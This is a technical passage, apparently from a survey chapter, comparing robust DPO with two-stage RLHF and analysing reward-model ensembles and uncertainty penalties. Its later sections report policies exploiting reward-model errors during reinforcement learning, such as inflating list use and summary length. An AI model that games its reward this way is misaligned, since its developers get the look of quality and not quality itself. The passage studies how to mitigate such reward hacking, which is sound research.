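This step works for every ambiguity set of comparisons. If a policy's margins equal a reward model's score differences, both have the same loss on each comparison, so both have the same worst-case weights.

For the reverse direction, suppose $\hat r$ minimizes the robust reward-model loss and the second stage, ordinary reinforcement learning, finds the exact optimal policy for it. The implicit reward of that policy is $\hat r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that subtracting a function of the prompt alone changes neither the preference probabilities nor the optimal policy, so the policy's robust DPO loss equals the robust loss of $\hat r$. If the model classes match, meaning that every available policy corresponds to an available reward model and vice versa, no policy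 can have a lower loss, because its implicit reward would then have a lower robust loss than $\hat r$. By the same argument, a policy that minimizes the robust DPO loss has an implicit reward that minimizes the robust reward-model loss, and ordinary reinforcement learning on this reward returns the policy.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove the equivalence for ordinary losses. It holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage, so gaps in the data affect both routes. If a response appears in no comparison, many policies may minimize the loss, and the two training procedures can reach different ones.

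Both routes must also use the same KL coefficient to give the same policy. In their experiments, Mandal and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 for PPO and 0.1 for DPO. For the same learned reward, the optimal log ratios between policy and reference policy are five times as large at 0.02 as at 0.1, so the two routes had different target policies even in theory.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the optimal policy to give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. A badly biased reference policy can prevent this. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response 5% and the rejected one 95%, the true reward difference is 2 and $\beta$ is 1. The optimal policy raises the preferred response only to 28%. DPO reaches the same policy, because with many labels, 88% of which favor the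 better response, its loss is lowest at a margin of 2, which corresponds to 28%. The two routes therefore agree whether or not the condition holds, and the condition determines whether the trained policy ranks the two responses as people do. Robust training is limited on both routes because the robust loss concerns the gain over the reference policy, and a good response can gain a lot and still be rare.

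### When prompt weights matter

So far the second stage has been ordinary reinforcement learning. Mandal and colleagues make it robust to a changed mix of prompts, but this produces the same policy if the policy can treat each prompt separately. The optimal-policy formula doesn't contain the prompt's weight, so its solution is already the best under every mix. The equivalence with robust DPO therefore still holds.

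Language models share parameters across prompts, so the weights can matter. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and there are two equally common prompts, each with a long and a short answer that the reference policy gives equally often. The long answer to the first prompt has a reward of 2, the short answer to the second has a reward of 1, and the other two answers have a reward of 0. A restricted policy must give the long answer with the same probability for both prompts.

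| Policy | Long answers, prompt 1 | Long answers, prompt 2 | Value, prompt 1 | Value, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choice for each prompt | 88% | 27% | 1.43 | 0.62 |
| Shared choice, ordinary training | 62% | 62% | 1.21 | 0.35 |
| Shared choice, radius 0.25 | 44% | 44% | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The adversary moves weight to the second prompt, where the value (expected reward minus the KL penalty) is lower, and the policy gives up some reward on the first prompt to improve on the second.

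Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 2 to both rewards for the second prompt changes no preference and leaves the ordinary second stage unaffected. But it gives the first prompt the lower value, so the adversary in a robust second stage shifts weight to that prompt, and the shared policy gives long answers 78% of the time instead of 44%. The robust second stage thus depends on constants that the comparisons can't determine. A neural reward model will assign some constant to each prompt, but its loss doesn't make these constants meaningful. Robust DPO avoids this problem because its adversary weights comparisons by how badly the policy fits their labels, and the constants cancel.

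### When one model class is too weak

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the model classes match. It assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, and scores each route's policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty. A reward class is too weak if it doesn't contain the true reward, and a policy class is too weak if it doesn't contain the optimal policy.

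| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Both routes reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy class too weak | The two-stage route is at least as good | Either can win; equal if the classes match |

These theorems concern ordinary losses, and how far they hold under robust training depends on what the adversary may change. If it can change only the mix of prompts and response pairs, and the reward class contains the true reward, then the true reward still minimizes the robust loss, because it gives the lowest expected loss on every pair. The inequalities in the table then still hold, provided that training finds this minimizer. There may be other minimizers, though. A total variation adversary puts no weight on the easiest pairs, so a reward function that fits those pairs somewhat worse can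 have the same robust loss.

Mandal and colleagues' adversary reweights whole comparisons, including their labels, and this changes the result even when both classes are strong enough. Suppose 88% of people prefer the better of two responses, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2. At a radius of 0.1, the adversary can lower this share to 78% by moving weight to the minority's labels, and the learned difference falls to 1.27. If the reference policy gives the better response a probability of 20% and $\beta$ is 1, both routes train a policy that gives it 47%, while the best policy for the true reward gives it 65%.

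Shi and colleagues show with a small example how a weak policy class hurts DPO. A prompt has two good responses with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy scores responses through features that place the bad response exactly halfway between the good ones, so raising one good response above the bad one lowers the other by the same amount. Each good response beats the bad one equally often in the comparisons, so their effects on the policy cancel and the DPO loss is lowest when the policy stays uniform. The two-stage route learns the rewards first, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy in the class. With $\beta=0.1$, this policy gives one of the good responses almost every time. Its value is 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the uniform policy and 0.96 for the best policy of any kind.

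Robust DPO stays at the uniform policy too. Every loss there is 0.69, so reweighting has no effect, and every other policy in the class has a higher average loss even without an adversary. The two-stage route outperforms robust DPO only at small radii. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, a radius of 0.05 shrinks the learned reward gap from 1 to 0.65 and leaves the policy's value at 0.89. Above a radius of about 0.10, the gap is too small to outweigh the KL penalty, and the two-stage policy becomes uniform.

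Swapping the restrictions reverses the result. If the reward model must use those features and the policy is unrestricted, the reward model scores all three responses equally. Reinforcement learning then leaves the reference policy unchanged, with a value of 0.67, while DPO reaches 0.96. The robust reward model also scores the responses equally at any radius. Robust DPO still achieves a higher value up to a radius of about 0.15, where the adversary has enough weight to balance the labels.

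When the classes match, the two routes give the same policy even if both classes are too weak. This also holds for robust losses, because the derivation at the start of the section doesn't use the true reward. Shi and colleagues also show that online DPO, which collects new comparisons of the current policy's responses, can outperform both routes in this case.

### Which class is weaker in practice

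A developer can't check whether a language model's policy class contains the optimal policy, but Shi and colleagues give a reason to expect more trouble there than with the reward. A reward model needs to score only finished responses. A policy writes one token at a time, and the optimal policy weights each token $y_t$ by an exponential in $q^\star/\beta$. Before the end of the response,

$$q^\star(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\!\Big(\frac{q^\star(s\mid x,y_{\le t})}{\beta}\Big)$$

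where $s$ is the next token, and at the final token $q^\star$ is the reward itself. The policy therefore has to represent how good the responses are that the reference policy would write after each possible token. Even a simple reward can give a complicated function of this kind.

Their experiments match the predictions. They used GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers, the two-stage route beat online DPO. When they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model, online DPO did better. These models are small, and in the tests with a strong reward, the two-stage route used the true reward directly instead of learning it from comparisons.

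*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proposes a fix for a weak policy class. During training, it adds a correction to the implicit reward so that the sum of the two can represent any reward function. The loss can then fit the true preferences even if the policy alone can't. This restores some of the flexibility DPO loses by not having a separate reward model.

### Fewer comparisons when the reward is simple

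With limited data, the two routes can give different policies even if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. Reward learning can exploit this sparsity, but the optimal policy for the first token depends on many more features because it also reflects which second token the reference policy is likely to produce.

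The table gives their bounds on the mean squared error of the reward differences, leaving out constants and minor terms. The last column shows the value of each bound for $d=1{,}000$, $k=10$ and a million comparisons.

| Method | Order of the error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model limited to $k$ features | $k\log d/n$ | 0.00007 |
| Reward model with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.008 |
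| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.001 |

The first reward model needs far fewer comparisons than DPO, but finding the right $k$ features can require searching through enormously many combinations. The second is practical to compute, but its bound is worse than DPO's in the example. This holds beyond the example, because Shi and colleagues' proof that DPO can't beat $d/n$ requires $n$ to be at least about $d^2$, and in that range $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ is always larger than $d/n$. The proven advantage therefore applies only to the first reward model, which developers don't use. For the quality of the final policy, the bounds separate the routes only when $n$ is between about $d^2$ and $d^3/(k\log d)$, or roughly 1 million to 14 million comparisons here.

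An experiment with ordinary training gives more support to the two-stage route. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety data set, GPT-2-large with a reward output was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, especially when data were scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, also concludes that the better route depends on the data as well as on what the models can represent.

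None of these rates covers robust losses. On either route, an adversary that concentrates the weight on a few comparisons leaves less data to average over, and it could put more weight on comparisons that suggest the wrong features.

### Why explicit reward models often generalize better

Swamy and colleagues ask why two-stage methods with reinforcement learning usually beat purely offline ones, even though neither the reward model nor newly sampled responses add information to the original comparisons. Their explanation is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. The two-stage route first finds a simple reward function and then considers only policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. They tested this explanation and several others on summarization and found less evidence against it than against any of the others.

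The difference appears in the reward models before any reinforcement learning. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compares explicit and implicit reward models trained from three base models with two to seven billion parameters. On new data from the training collection, neither type had an advantage, with the explicit one winning 52% of the experiments. On other collections it won more than 90%, and across the test settings the implicit one was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at most. The paper also uses each type to label new responses for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

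This gap is odd, because the two types can share the same base network, data and loss. They differ in how they compute the score. An explicit reward model applies one extra layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit one adds up the log probabilities of the tokens.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* tests the idea that implicit reward models struggle because they must also learn to write good responses, and proves that they don't have to learn this. To score every correct response higher than every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, the policy needs to multiply the probability of a correct response by at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy may still need about 45 million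 attempts to produce one.

They then trained both types of reward model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward model judged 99.3% of the test pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%, although the implicit model's policy never produced a correct route. This counts against the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate before it can judge. It is weaker evidence against Swamy and colleagues' explanation, which concerns how much data it takes to find a good policy.

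The paper's explanation is that implicit reward models rely more on the particular tokens in a response. It analyzes how one training step on a response changes the scores of other responses. For an explicit reward model, the change depends mainly on how similar the responses' internal representations are, so when the score of one response rises, the score of a paraphrase tends to rise too. The change depends more on the tokens themselves for an implicit model, so raising the score of one response can leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or lower it.

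This fits the results mentioned earlier from tests with six language models, where explicit reward models did better with changed wording but not with new subjects. These results give a developer who worries about new subjects little reason to prefer an explicit reward model. The case for one is stronger if the wording of responses will change, as it does when reinforcement learning updates the policy.

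The findings concern ordinary training, but reweighting does not change how each model computes its score. A robust DPO loss gives more weight to difficult wordings already in the data, but it has no mechanism for generalizing from them to paraphrases that are not in the data.

### Robust PPO and robust DPO side by side

Mandal and colleagues tested both routes on the same data sets and observed that robust DPO scores higher than robust PPO on unfamiliar data. The table gives their results for Gemma-2B-it in percent. For each robust method, it shows the score at the best radius for each column, which biases the comparison in favor of the robust methods. The reward-model rows come from single runs.

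| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.8 | 66.9 | 59.9 |
| Robust PPO | 60.3 | 68.1 | 61.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Robust DPO | 64.5 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary reward model | 76.5 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Robust reward model | 76.9 | 83.8 | 73.6 |

DPO leads even with ordinary training. On HHH-Alignment, its lead is 2.3 points with ordinary training and 2.5 with robust training, so robust training accounts for almost none of the difference. On MT-Bench, the lead grows from 1.2 to 2.8 points with robust training, and on Unified-Feedback it grows from 1.1 to 4.2.

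DPO and PPO also received very different amounts of training. DPO learned from 400,000 comparisons in about five hours, while PPO used 5,000 examples and ran for ten minutes. PPO's reward model also learned from 400,000 comparisons, but the policy had little time to learn from it. The reward models are at least 8 points more accurate than any policy in the table. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which compares the policy's raw probabilities without correcting for the reference policy.

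With the larger Mistral-7B-Instruct, ordinary PPO scored 42.1% on HHH-Alignment and 31.3% on MT-Bench, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Robust PPO reached 57.4% and 57.8% at its best radius, while ordinary DPO scored 75.5% and 67.7%. Because ordinary PPO scored below chance, it must have failed for some reason other than a shift in prompts, so these single runs can't show which route benefits more from an adversary.

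The comparison on RewardBench is somewhat fairer, because the DPO policies there learned from only 20,000 examples, four times as many as PPO. In single runs with Gemma, ordinary DPO averaged 50.3% and ordinary PPO 48.7%. Robust PPO reached 52.3% at its best radius, 0.1, slightly more than robust DPO at any radius up to 0.8. Robust DPO scored higher only at a radius of 1.0, where it reached 57.0%. Most of that gain came from mathematics, where its accuracy rose from 13% to 52%, which is about the level of guessing. Its programming score barely changed.

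## How ensembles and uncertainty penalties lower an uncertain reward

A reward model scores every response, including ones unlike anything in its training data, and a single score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In the earlier example, a learned reward of 6 for a response that nobody had compared raised its probability from 0.01 to 0.80. An ensemble can reveal some of these poorly supported scores. Developers train several reward models and have all of them score each response the policy writes during reinforcement learning. If the scores differ widely, the training comparisons probably didn't provide enough evidence to determine how good the response is, and developers can lower its reward.

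### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$ of $K$ reward models:

$$\underbrace{\hat\mu=\frac1K\sum_i r_i}_{\text{mean}}\qquad\quad \underbrace{\min_i r_i}_{\text{lowest score}}\qquad\quad \underbrace{\hat\mu-\lambda\,\hat\sigma^2}_{\text{variance penalty}}$$

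Here $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the scores and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Taking the mean reduces the effect of an inflated score but doesn't remove it, so a policy can still exploit one badly mistaken model. Taking the lowest score prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't score the response too high, but a single model that scores too low can then hold back a good response. The variance penalty is a compromise between the two, and it requires choosing $\lambda$.

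Suppose ten models score a response, and eight give it 2 while two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1, and subtracting $\lambda=0.5$ times the variance of 1.44 from the mean gives 0.68. The two low scores may reflect a real defect in the response, or they may be wrong. None of the three rules distinguishes these cases, and they differ only in how much weight they give to a minority of low scores.

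All of this assumes that the models' scores are on a common scale, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt leaves its comparisons unchanged, so each model may settle on a different constant. Suppose one model scores responses A and B at 3 and 0, and another scores both at 0. The lowest score is 0 for both responses, which reflects the doubt about A. Adding 4 to both of the second model's scores changes none of its preferences, but the lowest scores become 3 and 0, which no longer reflect that doubt. The variance is now 0.25 for A and 4 for B, so a variance penalty would fall mainly on B. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which pulls every model's scores toward zero.

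### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one worst-case problem. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution $p$. For an ensemble, $p$ gives each model's score a probability of $1/K$. An adversary may replace $p$ by any other distribution $Q$, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence between them:

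$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $Q$ to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives the adversary's best choice:

$$Q^\star(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The adversary tilts the distribution toward low rewards, much as KLDPO tilts the data toward comparisons with high losses. Since $\log(Q^\star/p)=-r/\beta-\log C$, the cost $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q^\star\|p)$ equals $-\mathbb{E}_{Q^\star}[r]-\beta\log C$. The expected reward cancels, which leaves

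$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2}-\cdots$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. With a very large $\beta$, only the mean remains. As $\beta$ approaches zero, tilting costs nothing and the adversary moves all the probability to the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, every term after the variance is zero, and the formula becomes the variance penalty with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

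For the ten models in the example, the formula and the variance approximation give these values:

| $\beta$ | Adversary's weight on the two low scorers | Exact robust reward | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 99% | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −0.60 | −1.48 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | −0.84 | −5.80 |

At $\beta=0.25$, the adversary puts almost all the weight on the low scorers, yet the exact reward stays above −1 because the penalty for raising their share from 20% to 100% is $0.25\log 5=0.40$. Below $\beta=0.3$, the approximation gives the response a lower reward than any of the ten models does, which no reweighting of the scores could produce. (The table divides by $K$ in the variance, as Coste and colleagues do. Hahami and colleagues divide by $K-1$, which would turn −1.48 into −1.80.) At $\beta=1$, the approximation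 is instead too high, because it ignores $\kappa_3$.

Small values of $\beta$ are common in practice. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.01 in most of their main runs, for which the formula gives $\lambda=50$. When choosing among sampled responses, they found that $\lambda=0.5$ worked best, which corresponds to $\beta=1$. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning $\lambda$ may compensate for a variance that misstates the true uncertainty. They also acknowledge that the adversary's penalty need not equal the KL coefficient, and say they tie the two for simplicity. The formula therefore offers a possible default for $\lambda$, but the derivation doesn't establish that this default is the correct setting.

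The choice of rule can greatly change the policy. In the optimal-policy formula, using the mean score is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the models' multipliers $e^{r_i/\beta}$, while the tilted reward takes their harmonic mean, which small values dominate. Suppose eight of ten models score the earlier response, which has a reference probability of 0.01, at 6, the other two score it 0, and all ten score everything else 0. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy gives the response a probability of 0.55 under the mean, 0.05 under the tilted reward and 0.01 under the lowest score. If the response is in fact excellent, the tilted reward and the lowest score give up nearly all of the gain available under the mean.

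Uncertainty alone doesn't require lower rewards. Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation without an adversary, in which the signs flip and the reward becomes $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. In the ten-model example, this is 1.79 at $\beta=1$, above the mean. The argument for lowering the reward is that reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward overrated responses, so overestimating a reward does more harm than underestimating it by the same amount.

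The formula also needs a good estimate of $p$, but most ensembles are small. With five models and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71% of the true variance. If 20% of plausible models would give a response a low score, a random ensemble of five has a 33% chance of including none of them, in which case all five models agree and no rule lowers the reward.

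### Worst nearby data or several plausible models

Robust reward estimation and an ensemble use the worst case at different moments. Mandal and colleagues fit one model to the worst nearby data. An ensemble corresponds to fitting a separate model to each nearby data set and taking the worst case afterwards. With $\mathcal{L}_Q(r)$ for the ordinary loss on comparisons drawn from $Q$, this means

$$\hat r_Q=\arg\min_r\;\mathcal{L}_Q(r)\quad\text{for each }Q\in\mathcal{U},\qquad\text{then}\qquad \tilde r(x,y)=\min_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\;\hat r_Q(x,y)$$

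Robust reward estimation uses its adversary only during training, before the policy generates any responses. The resulting model gives each response a single score, with no record of which other scores the data would have allowed. In an ensemble, each model fits its own data as well as it can, and the worst case is taken over the models' rewards for responses the policy has just generated. An ensemble can therefore lower the reward of a response that appears in no comparison, whereas the robust loss does not limit that reward.

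This gain depends on having a suitable set of reward models. Mandal and colleagues argue that an earlier method of this kind leaves it unclear how to choose the set. One option is to build the ensemble by resampling the data. Developers train each model on its own sample of $n$ comparisons, drawn at random with replacement from the original $n$. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the comparisons and repeats others.

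A short calculation shows which nearby data sets such an ensemble represents. Let $a_i$ be the rate at which the score of a new response changes when comparison $i$ gains weight and the model is refitted. At the fitted model these rates average zero, and we call their standard deviation $s$. Changing the weights from $1/n$ to $q_i$ moves the score by approximately $\sum_i q_i a_i$. Under random resampling, this shift has a standard deviation of $\sigma_{\text{boot}}=s/\sqrt n$. An adversary restricted to a chi-squared ball, $n\sum_i(q_i-1/n)^2\le\rho$, can lower the score by $\sqrt\rho\,s$. Hence

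$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}\hat r_Q(x,y)\;\approx\;\hat r_D(x,y)-\sqrt{\rho n}\;\sigma_{\text{boot}}(x,y)$$

where $\hat r_D$ is the ordinary reward model. Subtracting $k$ standard deviations of a resampled ensemble approximates the worst score that any data set within a radius of $k^2/n$ would produce.

That radius is tiny. The lowest of ten normally distributed scores lies on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, which corresponds to a radius of 0.000006 for 400,000 comparisons. The best chi-squared radius that Mandal and colleagues report is 0.2, which equals 0.4 in this notation because they halve the distance. Matching that radius with 400,000 comparisons would require going 400 standard deviations below the mean, far outside the range where the approximation holds. A resampled ensemble thus covers the data sets that chance could have produced from the same annotators and prompts.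 The wider ambiguity set is meant for shifts that can be much larger, such as a change in what users ask for.

The approximation also requires many comparisons, including some that bear on the response in question, and training that reaches the same best fit from any starting point. If a reward model has a separate adjustable score for every response, and no comparison includes a particular response, then every $a_i$ is zero and training leaves that response's score at its starting value in every resampled model. The models can then disagree about that response only because of something other than the data, such as different random starting points.

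Many published ensembles rely entirely on these other sources. Coste and colleagues train all five members on the same data, because smaller training sets would make each member less accurate. They vary only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. If the reward were linear in fixed features, with a single best fit, all five members would end up as the same model. Neural networks trained with different seeds reach different fits, so the members do disagree somewhat, but their disagreement no longer corresponds to any radius around the data.

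Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, instead use an ensemble of DPO policies, discussed in the next section, and train each member on a separate share of the comparisons. This makes the members' estimates independent. If each of five members has a one-half probability of overrating a response, all five overrate it only about 3% of the time, so the lowest estimate is rarely too high. But each member learns from only a fifth of the data, so in the paper's theory the best ensemble size is the smallest one that reliably keeps the lowest estimate from being too high.

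Reward models can disagree in ways that are hard to detect from their loss on the collected comparisons. For each task and model size, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models, with five fine-tuning seeds for each of five pretraining seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on summarization and helpfulness, two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different responses first among 16 samples more than half the time. Agreement on summaries fell further as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point.

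The worst case over rewards can itself take two forms. The lowest-score rule lets the adversary pick a different model for every response. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, make it pick one model for the whole policy:

$$\max_\pi\;\Big[\lambda\,J_{\hat r}(\pi)+(1-\lambda)\min_{i}J_{r_i}(\pi)\Big]$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the policy's expected reward under $r$ minus the KL penalty, $\hat r$ is the reward model they trust most, and $\lambda$ now sets the balance between trust and caution. Suppose one model scores two responses 2 and 0 and another scores them 0 and 2. The lowest score is 0 for both responses, so neither seems worth producing. A policy that gives each response half the time has an average reward of 1 under either model, and the whole-policy worst case recognizes this. Yan and colleagues include the trusted reward because a pure worst case tends to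 produce a policy that is mediocre everywhere.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Training and scoring with five separate reward models takes about five times the compute and memory of using one. The usual way to reduce this is to share the backbone, the large pretrained network that turns a prompt and response into a vector $z$, and duplicate only the heads, the small output layers that turn $z$ into a score. Yan and colleagues do this and assign each training example at random to one head. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and they use the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation as the reward.

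When heads share the same input vector, their disagreement can't reflect a feature the vector lacks. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, a 2026 study of models that predict a robot's movements, gives some idea of how much this matters by comparing five heads on a shared network with five independent networks. The independent networks improved the ratio of actual error to ensemble spread by a factor of 2.0, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters. With equal capacity, the improvement was a factor of 1.8, which was too small for that test to distinguish from noise.

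*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, covers several other designs. One trains a separate low-rank adapter for each member, a small set of adjustable weights that modifies every layer of the network. Another uses a single DPO policy and switches off random parts of its final representation, so that repeated scoring gives a spread of implicit rewards. A third, the Bayesian last layer, needs no second model at all. It treats the weights of a linear head as uncertain and computes the standard deviation of the score directly:

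$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top+\alpha I$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ represent the preferred and rejected responses in comparison $i$, $w_i$ is largest when the model scores them about equally, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights are assumed to be near zero before seeing any data. Suppose $z$ has two features, $\alpha=1$, and the data consist of 100 close comparisons ($w_i=0.25$) whose responses differ by 1 in the first feature and not at all in the second. A response with only the first feature then has an uncertainty of 0.20, and one with only the second has an uncertainty of 1. Unlike resampling, this method assigns high uncertainty to a direction that no comparison covers. It still depends on a fixed backbone, so an unusual response gets low uncertainty if its vector resembles those in the data.

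*RewardUQ* finds that no method is best throughout and that the starting model matters more than the choice of method. Shared heads and the Bayesian last layer did much better on a starting model already tuned for reward modeling than on a general one, whereas adapters and dropout, which retrain the network, were less sensitive to the starting model. These tests measure accuracy and confidence on ready-made comparisons, so they don't show how the estimates behave once a policy starts to exploit them.

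Weight averaging saves the most compute at scoring time but gives up the uncertainty estimate. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network and average their weights into a single model. The shared pretraining keeps the models similar enough for averaging to work, and the researchers vary the data order, learning rate, dropout and starting checkpoint to make them differ. They argue that each run memorizes wrong labels in its own way, so averaging the weights weakens what was memorized and keeps what the runs have in common. Developers still have to fine-tune every model. Because the averaged model returns only one score, they also have no disagreement to penalize unless they keep the separate models, which brings back the extra compute at scoring time.

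### Errors that every member shares

If every model overrates a response by the same amount $c$, the mean, the lowest score, the variance-penalized score and the tilted reward all rise by $c$. When all ten models score the uncovered response 6, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 0.80 again, whichever rule developers use.

Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors even among reward models with different pretraining seeds. In their helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the model was trained for quality, and they became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. The individual reward models encouraged the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about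 close calls, but far from the training data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Worst-case reweighting might help with some of these errors. If all ensemble members reward length, the reweighting would give more weight to comparisons in which the longer summary lost, provided the data contain enough of them.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put shared errors into numbers. They write each model's score as the true quality plus an offset for the prompt plus an error $e_j$ that depends on the response. If the errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\varrho$ between models, then

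$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1K+\frac{K-1}{K}\varrho\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\sigma^2\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,(1-\varrho)$$

where $\bar e$ is the error of the ensemble mean and disagreement is the variance of the scores across models, once they share the same prompt offset. The two quantities always add up to $\sigma^2$. For five models with $\sigma^2=1$:

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement |
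|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A variance penalty therefore shrinks just as the ensemble mean becomes less reliable. Adding models also has limited value. The average of $K$ models with error correlation $\varrho$ has the same error variance as the average of $K/(1+(K-1)\varrho)$ independent ones, a number that never exceeds $1/\varrho$. In one audit, Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

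Ensembles also limit how much a search can exploit errors in the reward. Developers might have a fixed policy write $N$ responses and pick the one with the highest mean score. If the errors have sufficiently thin tails, that score overstates the response's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log N}$ on average, apart from the prompt offset. For normally distributed errors, $v$ is the variance of the mean's error. With 16 responses and $\sigma^2=1$, the bound is 2.35 for one model, 1.82 for five models with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.67 for infinitely many. The bound also holds for some searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors keep meeting the same tail condition as the search adapts. A policy trained against the ensemble may break this condition, because it moves toward responses with larger errors.

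No analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. If all ten models score long answers 3 points higher, long answers may really be better by 3, or all the models may overrate them by 3. The scores and the disagreement are the same in both cases. Developers need an outside measure of quality, such as an answer key, but Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in that measure looks exactly like an error shared by every model. Two measures with independent errors would solve this, since only the models' own errors appear in both comparisons. Even on a mathematics task with an answer key, they had only 80 pairs of responses to estimate the shared error, and they calculate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000. Open-ended writing has no answer key, and the two outside judges they tried for it tended to rank responses in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.21.

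## Adding reward uncertainty to direct preference optimization

An ensemble of reward models can lower an uncertain reward before reinforcement learning uses it. DPO never scores new responses, so its loss has to account for reward uncertainty. Some methods let an adversary choose the reward function, and others use an explicit reward model as a teacher.

### An adversary that chooses the reward

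Liu and colleagues look for the policy that does best when an adversary picks the reward function. The adversary tries to make the policy look bad, but it pays for every comparison that its reward explains poorly:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_r\;\Big\{\eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_R(r)\Big\}$$

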